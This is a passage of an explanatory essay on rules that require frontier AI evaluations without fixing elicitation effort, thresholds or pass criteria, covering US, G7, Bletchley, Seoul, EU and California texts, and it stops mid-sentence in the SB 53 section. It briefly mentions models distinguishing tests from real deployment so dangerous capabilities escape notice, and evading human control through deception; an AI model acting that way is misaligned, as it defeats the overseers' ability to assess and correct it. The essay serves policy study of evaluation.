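# Rules that require AI evaluations without saying how to do them, and the standards written to fill the gap

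## What must be settled before an evaluation can give a definite answer?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer builds it. General-purpose means the same model can write software, answer questions about biology and hold a conversation. Definitions differ on where the frontier begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier AI if it trails the best available by no more than a year, and each law on the subject sets its own boundary.

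Some of these models' capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for a thief. Governments want to know about such capabilities before release, because afterwards the people who might misuse them have access too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly but evidence of harm arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. Testing before release is one way to get evidence sooner, and it has already changed what companies do. According to the report, several developers added safeguards against misuse, such as refusal training or a filter, to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give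 novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

Between 2023 and 2025, governments used voluntary commitments, executive orders and laws to get developers to run AI evaluations. Most of these documents contain little about how hard evaluators should try to draw out a capability, what level of capability counts as dangerous, or what result counts as a pass. Evaluators also had no settled practice to follow. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still stated that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

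### From a task to a decision

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI model or system that provides evidence about its capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, covers the common methods in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, which lets evaluators compare models. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. An uplift study is an experiment on people. For example, one group might have an AI model and another only web search while both attempt steps of a protocol for making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results indicates how much the model helps.

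An evaluation starts with a risk model, an account of who might do what harm and by what route. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe the process at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute). Evaluators there consider whether a layperson or a specialist would be asking for help, and write questions close to what that person would ask. They write marking guidance, collect the model's answers and have a second AI model mark them, after checking its marks against those of human experts. They also put the questions to people, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what a novice or an expert would get.

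Tests of agents, which act over many steps with software tools, need more components. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with a stated way to succeed, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it use tools and carry out actions. After scoring, someone compares the scores with a level set beforehand and decides whether to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards.

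Flaws in a test can make a score misleading even before anyone compares it with another. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader had rejected answers such as 96.12 because it expected 96.124991, and that some task descriptions were ambiguous. After these faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. The first score lacked internal validity, the degree to which a result reflects what the evaluator set out to test rather than flaws in the test.

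External validity is the degree to which a result holds in real use. AISI tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks, which lack the defenders and alarms that many real networks have. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI therefore declined to say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. Models can also now tell a test from real deployment more often, Bengio and colleagues report, so a dangerous capability could escape notice.

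### Five questions

Even a valid test gives no definite answer until whoever writes the requirement to evaluate, or whoever carries it out, has settled five things.

1. Which capability does the evaluator test? "Cyber risk" is too broad to test. "Taking over a small company's network without human help" is something a model either does or fails to do. The answer should also cover whether the safeguards are on. With them off, the evaluator learns the most the model could do; with them on, what a user could still get out of it.
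2. With what elicitation effort? Elicitation is work done to draw out what a model can do, such as better prompts, tools, more attempts, more computing time or extra training. Elicitation effort is how much skill, time, computing and access the evaluator spends on it.
3. Against what threshold? This is the level of capability or risk at which the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release.
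4. Under what pass criterion? This is the rule that turns test results into a verdict on whether the model has reached the threshold.
5. Who judges the result?

Thresholds are easy to confuse with pass criteria, which are the rules for judging a measurement against a threshold. A speed limit of 50 km/h, for example, is a threshold, but police also need a rule for handling a radar reading of 52. The rule might be to subtract 3 km/h for instrument error and fine the driver only if the result is above 50. The driver at 52 would then go free, but would be fined under the same limit if the rule made no allowance for error.

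Few of these decisions may be public, as a recent American programme shows. On 3 August 2026, a White House official said that the Trump administration had finalised voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking capabilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At that date, outsiders knew which capability the government meant to test but not what score would cause concern.

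### One model, two verdicts

Small choices of method can decide the outcome. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a set on any attempt, and the attempts are independent. The tasks represent a dangerous capability, so a higher score is more worrying, and the threshold is 50%. If the evaluator allows one attempt per task, the model scores about 10%, far below the threshold.

Now let the evaluator allow ten attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The expected score is what remains:

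1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A score of 65% puts the model over the 50% threshold, although the model, the tasks and the threshold are the same as before. The expected score is 47% with six attempts and 52% with seven. A requirement that sets a 50% threshold but no number of attempts therefore lets whoever runs the test determine the verdict by choosing how many attempts to allow.

Ten attempts raise a score this far only if the model has an equal chance of success on every task. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine scores 10% whether it gets one attempt or ten. A single-attempt score of 10% is therefore compatible with a ten-attempt score anywhere between 10% and 65%, and the evaluator has to run the extra attempts to find out which. A criterion can also require success on every attempt. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which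 has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in three out of three.

AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it tested in April 2026, show the same ambiguity in practice. One of its simulations is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. AISI found that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. By these results, the model can take over the network if the criterion is one complete success or half the steps on average, but not if it is success in most attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That would satisfy a majority rule but not the 80% reliability that AISI uses when it estimates how long a cyber task a model can handle.

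The right criterion depends on the risk. An intruder who can retry easily and see when an attack has worked needs only one success. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may be unable to tell one good answer from nine bad ones, so the model's usual performance matters more. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically collected five answers to each question and averaged the grades, but noted that the best of several answers might be more informative under some risk models.

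McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let models submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether it was right. In the other, it received only a neutral acknowledgement. Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. Feedback added a varying amount to these gains, and it mattered most on a set of expert-level academic questions and a set of software repair tasks. An evaluator who allows many attempts should therefore also specify what feedback the model gets between them.

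Elicitation effort includes computing as well as attempts. Evaluators usually measure computing in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model completed the 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million extended this to roughly 14 hours. Extra computing does not always help. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual token limit. But if a score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. Hardware can also affect scores. Anthropic found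 a gap of 6 percentage points on one coding benchmark between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

Evaluators have to settle how much effort to put into elicitation, and a common answer is as much as a realistic attacker would make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the documents in which developers describe their risks, thresholds and planned responses, including whether they justify that their elicitation matches what potential attackers could do. It gives one developer half marks on this because the developer listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) and tool use but did not show that these would suffice. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends testing against a specific kind of adversary, such as someone who has stolen a model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, and advises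 against assuming unlimited resources.

Evaluators may have reason to try harder than today's attackers can. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen aimed at an upper bound, partly because techniques that only experts have now may soon be available to anyone through a chat window. They called this a compromise; ideally, they would have repeated the elicitation for each type of user, with the tools that user would have. A single upper bound may overstate what a novice could do this year, so a requirement should state which of the two an evaluation must estimate.

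### How much twenty tasks can show

So far the arithmetic has treated the model's success rate as known. In practice an evaluator estimates it from a limited number of tasks. Suppose that a model gets one attempt at each of 20 tasks and solves 8, for a score of 40%. Another 20 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different score. The textbook formula for the uncertainty in a proportion gives:

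0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.40 ± 0.21

The rough 95% interval therefore runs from 19% to 61%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. With a threshold of 50%, the evaluator could defensibly report either that the model is below the threshold, because the estimate is 40%, or that the test has not shown it is safely below, because the upper bound is 61%.

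The pass criterion has to specify whether the estimate or the upper bound must fall below the threshold. A model that solves 9 of the 20 tasks passes if the criterion uses the estimate, but a model can solve at most 5 if it uses the upper bound. This choice also determines who bears the burden of proof. A regulator who uses the estimate accepts a good chance of clearing a model that is actually above the threshold. One who uses the upper bound will sometimes hold back a harmless model because the test was small. The developers that added safeguards in 2025 because they "could not rule out" a danger were, in effect, using the upper bound.

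More tasks narrow the interval, though slowly. A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks has an upper bound of 49.6% by the same formula, just below the 50% threshold. But the verdict can also depend on the choice of formula. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that the formula used here, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives intervals that are too narrow when tests are small. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals over the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact but tends to be too wide. For 40 of 100, the Wilson upper bound is 49.8% and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 50.3%, so a strict regulator would reach different verdicts with the two.

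The textbook formula fails worst when a model solves none of the tasks, which is the result a safety team most hopes to see. If a model solves none of 20 tasks, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that the model can never succeed. The Wilson upper bound for the same result is 16%. NIST has published a more elaborate statistical approach, illustrated with 22 models on three benchmarks. No such method corrects for a bad task or a half-hearted attempt at elicitation, because the interval covers only chance variation in which tasks were drawn.

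### When the developer supplies every answer

Developers usually have the best access to their own models and the staff who know them best, which is a good reason for them to run evaluations. But it is a problem when the same company also chooses the capability, the level of effort, the threshold and the pass criterion, and then gives the verdict. It could honestly report either 10% or 65% for the first model above, and either 40% or "possibly as high as 61%" for the twenty tasks.

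Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict of interest. The company that judges whether a model is too risky to release is also trying to improve it, ship it quickly and keep its market position. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test's scope or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues also point to groupthink, the tendency of people in close teams to keep their doubts to themselves.

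Evaluators may distort results without acting in bad faith. Accountants have debated the same problem for decades. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) blamed mainly unconscious bias. They argued that when the rules leave room for judgement and auditors are close to their clients, even honest and meticulous people can distort the numbers without meaning to. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* adds that companies hire, pay and can fire the auditors who check them. An AI developer's own evaluators are even closer to the company because they are its employees. Neither paper measured this bias at AI developers, so its size there can only be inferred, but the conditions look similar because evaluators use a good deal of judgement and one result suits their employer better than the other.

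The CORE-Bench episode suggests one way the bias could operate. A developer whose model scores 42% on a useful skill has good reason to look for faults in the test. If the skill were dangerous and the threshold were 50%, the developer would welcome the same score and might not check whether the grader was rejecting correct answers. Writing down every choice about the evaluation before the first trial would leave less room for this bias, though the developer would still make those choices with a fair idea of what its model can do.

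## What did the commitments and orders of 2023 and 2024 ask developers to test?

The first government texts on testing frontier models left most of the five questions for developers to answer. Five texts appeared between July 2023 and May 2024, and four were voluntary. The fifth, an American executive order, required companies to report test results but left NIST to write the method later.

### The White House commitments

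On 21 July 2023, President Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments by seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, the first of which is to conduct "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies agreed to give "significant attention" to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; what a system can do with tools or physical equipment; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias.

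The document does not specify which weapon, kind of user, tools or number of attempts evaluators should use to test whether a model can "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development. It also sets no capability level at which a company must hold a model back, and gives no rule for interpreting a score. The companies did agree to publish reports on major new models, including the results of adversarial tests of "fitness for deployment". But each company could decide what made a model fit, and could leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if it thought publishing them would be irresponsible.

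The commitments on particular models also applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 among the examples of that frontier. This limit appeared in an accompanying document, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023). The companies had therefore not committed to red-team models already on the market, or later models that only matched them.

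The companies would draw on "independent domain experts" to judge their systems. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. Its stated policy was that safe AI needs "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". Its reporting duties fell on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to meet five conditions:

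- It trained on broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means learning from patterns in the data without human labels.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It worked across a wide range of contexts.
- It showed, or someone could easily modify it to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

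The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The third was evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards. This and the phrase about easy modification suggest that an evaluator should test with safeguards off and perhaps after some extra training. But the order did not define how much work counts as easy, or what counts as a "high level" of performance.

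The definition also had a practical flaw, because nobody can tell whether a model meets the fifth condition without testing it first. The order got around this with a computing threshold. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report large computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the general threshold in under two weeks:

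10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the lowest computing threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". So nearly a year after the order, the reporting duty mainly concerned models that companies were still building or planning.

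This threshold determined who had to report but did not measure danger. A dangerous model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would have fallen outside the order's interim reporting duty. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), some experts liked thresholds based on computing power because outsiders can verify them, while others warned that developers can game them. They widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

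#### Reporting before there was a method

Companies above the threshold had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how the companies protected those weights, and their red-team results. The tests were to be "based on guidance developed by NIST". The order gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to establish guidelines with "appropriate procedures and processes" for red-teaming. But the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports, and it sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, six months before NIST's deadline.

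The drafters had foreseen this interval. Until NIST's guidance existed, companies had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in four areas:

- how far the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of ways to exploit them;
- "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events";
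- the possibility that the model could replicate or spread itself.

Because of the word "any", the interim rule required no minimum amount of testing. A company that had run no tests in an area had nothing to report on it. If anything, the rule gave a cautious legal department a reason to prefer fewer tests, since each one could produce a result that the company would have to hand over.

The four areas on the interim list also left out helping people make nuclear weapons and deceiving overseers, although a model that did either could qualify as dual-use under the definition. The order defined red-teaming broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A company could meet that description by checking whether its model refused harmful requests, without testing it with the safeguards off.

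The rule proposed in September 2024 set reporting deadlines but did not specify a number of attempts, time budget or level of expertise for the tests. Companies would notify the bureau every quarter of relevant activities planned for the next six months, answer its questions within 30 days and correct incomplete answers within 14. The bureau would keep the answers confidential. The order required companies to report "on an ongoing basis", and the proposed quarterly schedule did not depend on release dates. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) instead described the order as requiring companies to share safety test results before releasing a model to the public.

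The order and the proposed rule also did not set a test result at which a company had to delay a model or add safeguards. Companies would describe what they had done to meet "safety objectives", which the order did not define. The legal basis, the Defense Production Act, helps to explain this. The Act lets the government demand information from industry for national defence, and the bureau planned to use the answers to decide whether the government itself needed to act.

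#### What the revocation ended

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in an order that rescinded many of Biden's actions (*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that this halted both the companies' duty to submit safety test results and the proposed rule. Agencies had already finished much of the other work, and an industry representative expected their guidance to stay in place unless the agencies replaced it. On 23 January, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told officials to review everything done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of AI "dominance".

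NIST's guidelines could therefore remain in use after the order ended, but the federal reporting duty that would have given them force was gone. Federal testing is now voluntary again under Executive Order 14409 of 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### The G7 code and the Bletchley statement

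The G7 governments published a voluntary code on the same day that Biden signed his order. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", including red-teaming, at several points in a system's life and particularly before release. Its list of seven risk areas repeats much of the White House wording and adds nuclear risks, threats to democratic values and human rights, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

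Under the code, developers should attend to these risks "as appropriate" and seek to ensure that their systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but the code doesn't explain how to judge what is unreasonable. It is stronger on records. Developers should try to make the data, processes and decisions behind a system traceable, document their testing, and publish details of their evaluations. Good records would let an outsider see how hard an evaluator had tried, though the code does not specify which test settings to record. The G7 later produced a reporting framework, with support from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, meant to make companies' measures comparable. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes the framework and adds that comparing AI systems requires clear quality metrics for the tests.

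At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain on 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading AI companies endorsed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which dealt more directly with who should do the testing. *Safety Testing* called for the risks of new models to be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". It made developers responsible for working to "devise and conduct safety testing" and gave governments a growing role in ensuring that external evaluations take place. Rappler quoted Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, as explaining that "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework".

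Britain launched AISI to do some of that testing. Its first goal was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. The statement offered only a plan to work on methods together and to develop shared standards "in due course". TechFinitive's *Governments vow to safety test AI. Now for the tricky bit* said it was "far from clear" how governments would do the testing.

The government told the UK Parliament that companies at the summit had also committed to work with AISI to allow testing before deployment, but the published statement does not require them to give AISI access.

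### Seoul: each company sets its own threshold

On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the policy archive AGORA, records the terms. Companies agreed to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. They also agreed to assess whether a model had breached a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy" it if they could not bring the risk back below that threshold.

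This was the first of the five texts to connect a test result to a decision about a model. But the companies chose the thresholds, and they could define them by capability, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or a mixture. Two companies could therefore keep the promise they made in Seoul and still reach different conclusions about the same model with the same safeguards. Suppose a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen when its safeguards are off, and a filter blocks nearly all such requests. The model exceeds the threshold if a company defines it by capability alone, but may not if the company defines it by the risk that remains after filtering.

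This freedom had some limits. A company had to explain how it set its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk. It was to take input from trusted parties, including its home government "as appropriate". The text also stated that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". That comes close to requiring a pass criterion, but a company did not have to publish one, and the text did not specify who should be able to make the assessment. Companies also had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part, so a company could comply by saying that none did. The text did not address elicitation effort.

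Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. When the summit closed, 27 countries committed to developing shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than a year later, the experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* still disagreed about how to set thresholds and what companies should do after breaching one.

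#### Who published a framework

Three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR is a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded all sixteen companies after the deadline of 10 February 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus. The Midas Project (2025) found the thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including those that had published on time. The grades reflect the group's own judgement, but METR's count of published documents is consistent with them.

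METR's March 2025 edition of *Common Elements* lists twelve companies with published policies. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* marked xAI's document as a draft. The other two companies, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen signatories. Four companies had joined the commitments since the Seoul summit. Of the other six original signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

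METR's December 2025 edition names the same twelve companies, so no other signatory had joined the list in the nine months since March.

### The blanks in one table

In the table, "blank" means that the text gives no usable answer.

| Text | Which capability? | Elicitation effort | Threshold | Pass criterion | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Five risk areas | Blank | Blank | Blank | The company, with outside experts; no auditor named |
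| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Four risk areas until NIST's guidance | Left to NIST | Blank for danger; 10²⁶ operations for reporting | Blank | The company tests; the government receives the results |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Seven risk areas | Blank | "Unreasonable risks", undefined | Blank | The company and unnamed external testers |
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Potentially harmful capabilities, especially in national security, public safety and society | Blank; shared methods to follow | Blank | Blank | Developers and governments |
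| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Severe risks that the company identifies | Blank | The company sets and explains it | Blank, though a breach should be assessable | The company; outsiders optional |

### Why the wording stayed general

The drafters' most common explanation was that the science was immature. The White House document calls evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Bletchley statement calls it "a complex technical challenge". The Seoul companies reserved the right to change their approaches because of "the evolving state of the science". Several supporters saw this freedom to change as a strength. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield praised the flexibility.

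Governments also wanted something in place quickly. The White House called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues. The G7 urged developers to follow its code while governments worked on more lasting or detailed rules. Companies also had to be willing to sign the voluntary texts, and rivals in several countries would probably have found specific numbers harder to agree on than general principles.

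Even supporters of the Seoul commitments thought them insufficient. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Yi Zeng, who directs a Beijing centre for long-term AI, wanted thresholds to be "interoperable" across companies and countries, but sixteen companies choosing their thresholds separately were unlikely to achieve that.

Immature science is a good reason for leaving out thresholds and pass criteria. In 2023 nobody had a well-founded score at which a model became dangerous, and a fixed limit on attempts or tokens would soon have been outdated, since AISI later found that extra computing raised scores substantially. But none of the five texts expressly required companies to disclose their elicitation effort, such as how many attempts they allowed, with which tools and how much computing. Immature science is a weaker reason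 for that omission, because a company can disclose its effort before anyone knows the right amount, and readers could then judge a low score for themselves.

The one binding text had the same omission, so the fact that the other commitments were voluntary does not explain it either. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to demand records as well as results. The proposed rule would have let officials ask about more than the listed topics, including the test settings, but Trump revoked the order before the rule took effect.

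## What do the EU and US state laws require, and why did they leave the method open?

Now that the US federal reporting duty is gone, the binding rules on evaluating frontier models come from the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois. Such a law can require a company to test its models, to describe how it tests them, or to follow its own description. A company that never tests its models would break a duty to test. But it could meet a duty to describe by publishing that it runs no tests, and a duty to follow that description would then require nothing more.

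The EU requires companies to test their models, while the states require them to describe their practices and penalize those that depart from what they described. California adopted this approach after its governor vetoed a bill that went further.

### The EU's missing protocols

The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the models' high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale to the products and people that depend on the models. The market effect may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document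 adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks.

The duty began on 2 August 2025, when no official protocol existed for it. The EU's official protocols are harmonised standards. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) explain in *Standard Setting* that legislators state which safety outcomes companies must achieve, and technical experts later write down how. The European Commission requests a standard, two standards bodies called CEN and CENELEC draft it, and the Commission checks the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may ignore the standard and interpret the law for themselves. Those that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities have to prove a breach, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

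The Commission has requested standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, but none on evaluating general-purpose models. All ten concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for screening job applicants. Pouget and colleagues noted in a July 2025 update that the Commission might request standards for other parts of the Act later.

Even the standards that the Commission did request are late. Its request, adopted in May 2023, set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed on exceptional measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). They adopted one on quality management on 12 July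 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026)). That standard covers how a company organises its work and doesn't address details such as how many attempts an evaluator should give a model.

Even if "standardised" in Article 55 need not mean officially approved, providers had little to follow in August 2025. Evaluators already had public benchmarks and common red-teaming practices, which might satisfy the article, but NIST found five months later that consistent practices were only starting to appear. A provider may also have to choose between the method that most evaluators share and the one that reflects the state of the art, because evaluators need time to try out a protocol and agree on it, and by then researchers may have a better one.

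#### Codes of practice as a stopgap

The drafters of the Act expected standards to take time. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Providers that follow neither must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission has endorsed a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Code is voluntary and covers evaluation in far more detail than the Act. Unlike a harmonised standard, it does not give providers that follow it a presumption of conformity.

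#### Enforcement from August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking Article 55. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines on 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

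The European Commission's AI Office plans to start with talks rather than fines. It had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, and the Commission called these its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue or intensify them.

Suppose a provider gave a model one attempt at each task and found nothing alarming. To fine the provider, the Commission would have to argue that one attempt fell short of the state of the art, without an official standard that defines the term. Access to the model would help, because the Commission could rerun the tasks with ten attempts each and show how the results differ. The power to test is therefore more useful than the power to demand documents, at least until someone writes a standard.

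### California's two attempts

California's first attempt was Senator Scott Wiener's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024). The version that reached the governor required developers to assess whether a very large model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, before using or releasing it. It also required them to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and to hire an independent auditor every year. It prohibited them from releasing a model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

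SB 1047 did not define an unreasonable risk or set a number of test attempts. But it would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Such a record has to include the attempts, tools and computing used, so developers would have had to document their elicitation effort, which none of the commitments and orders of 2023 and 2024 had expressly required.

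Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. A group of experts then advised the state, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". Within weeks of the final version, Wiener put the report's ideas into a new bill, SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged him to proceed.

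SB 53 became less specific as legislators amended it. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that one version required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators first removed the audit requirement, then replaced the detailed account of testing procedures with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects. Newsom signed this version on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

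#### What SB 53 requires

The law covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits this to incidents in which a model does one of three things:

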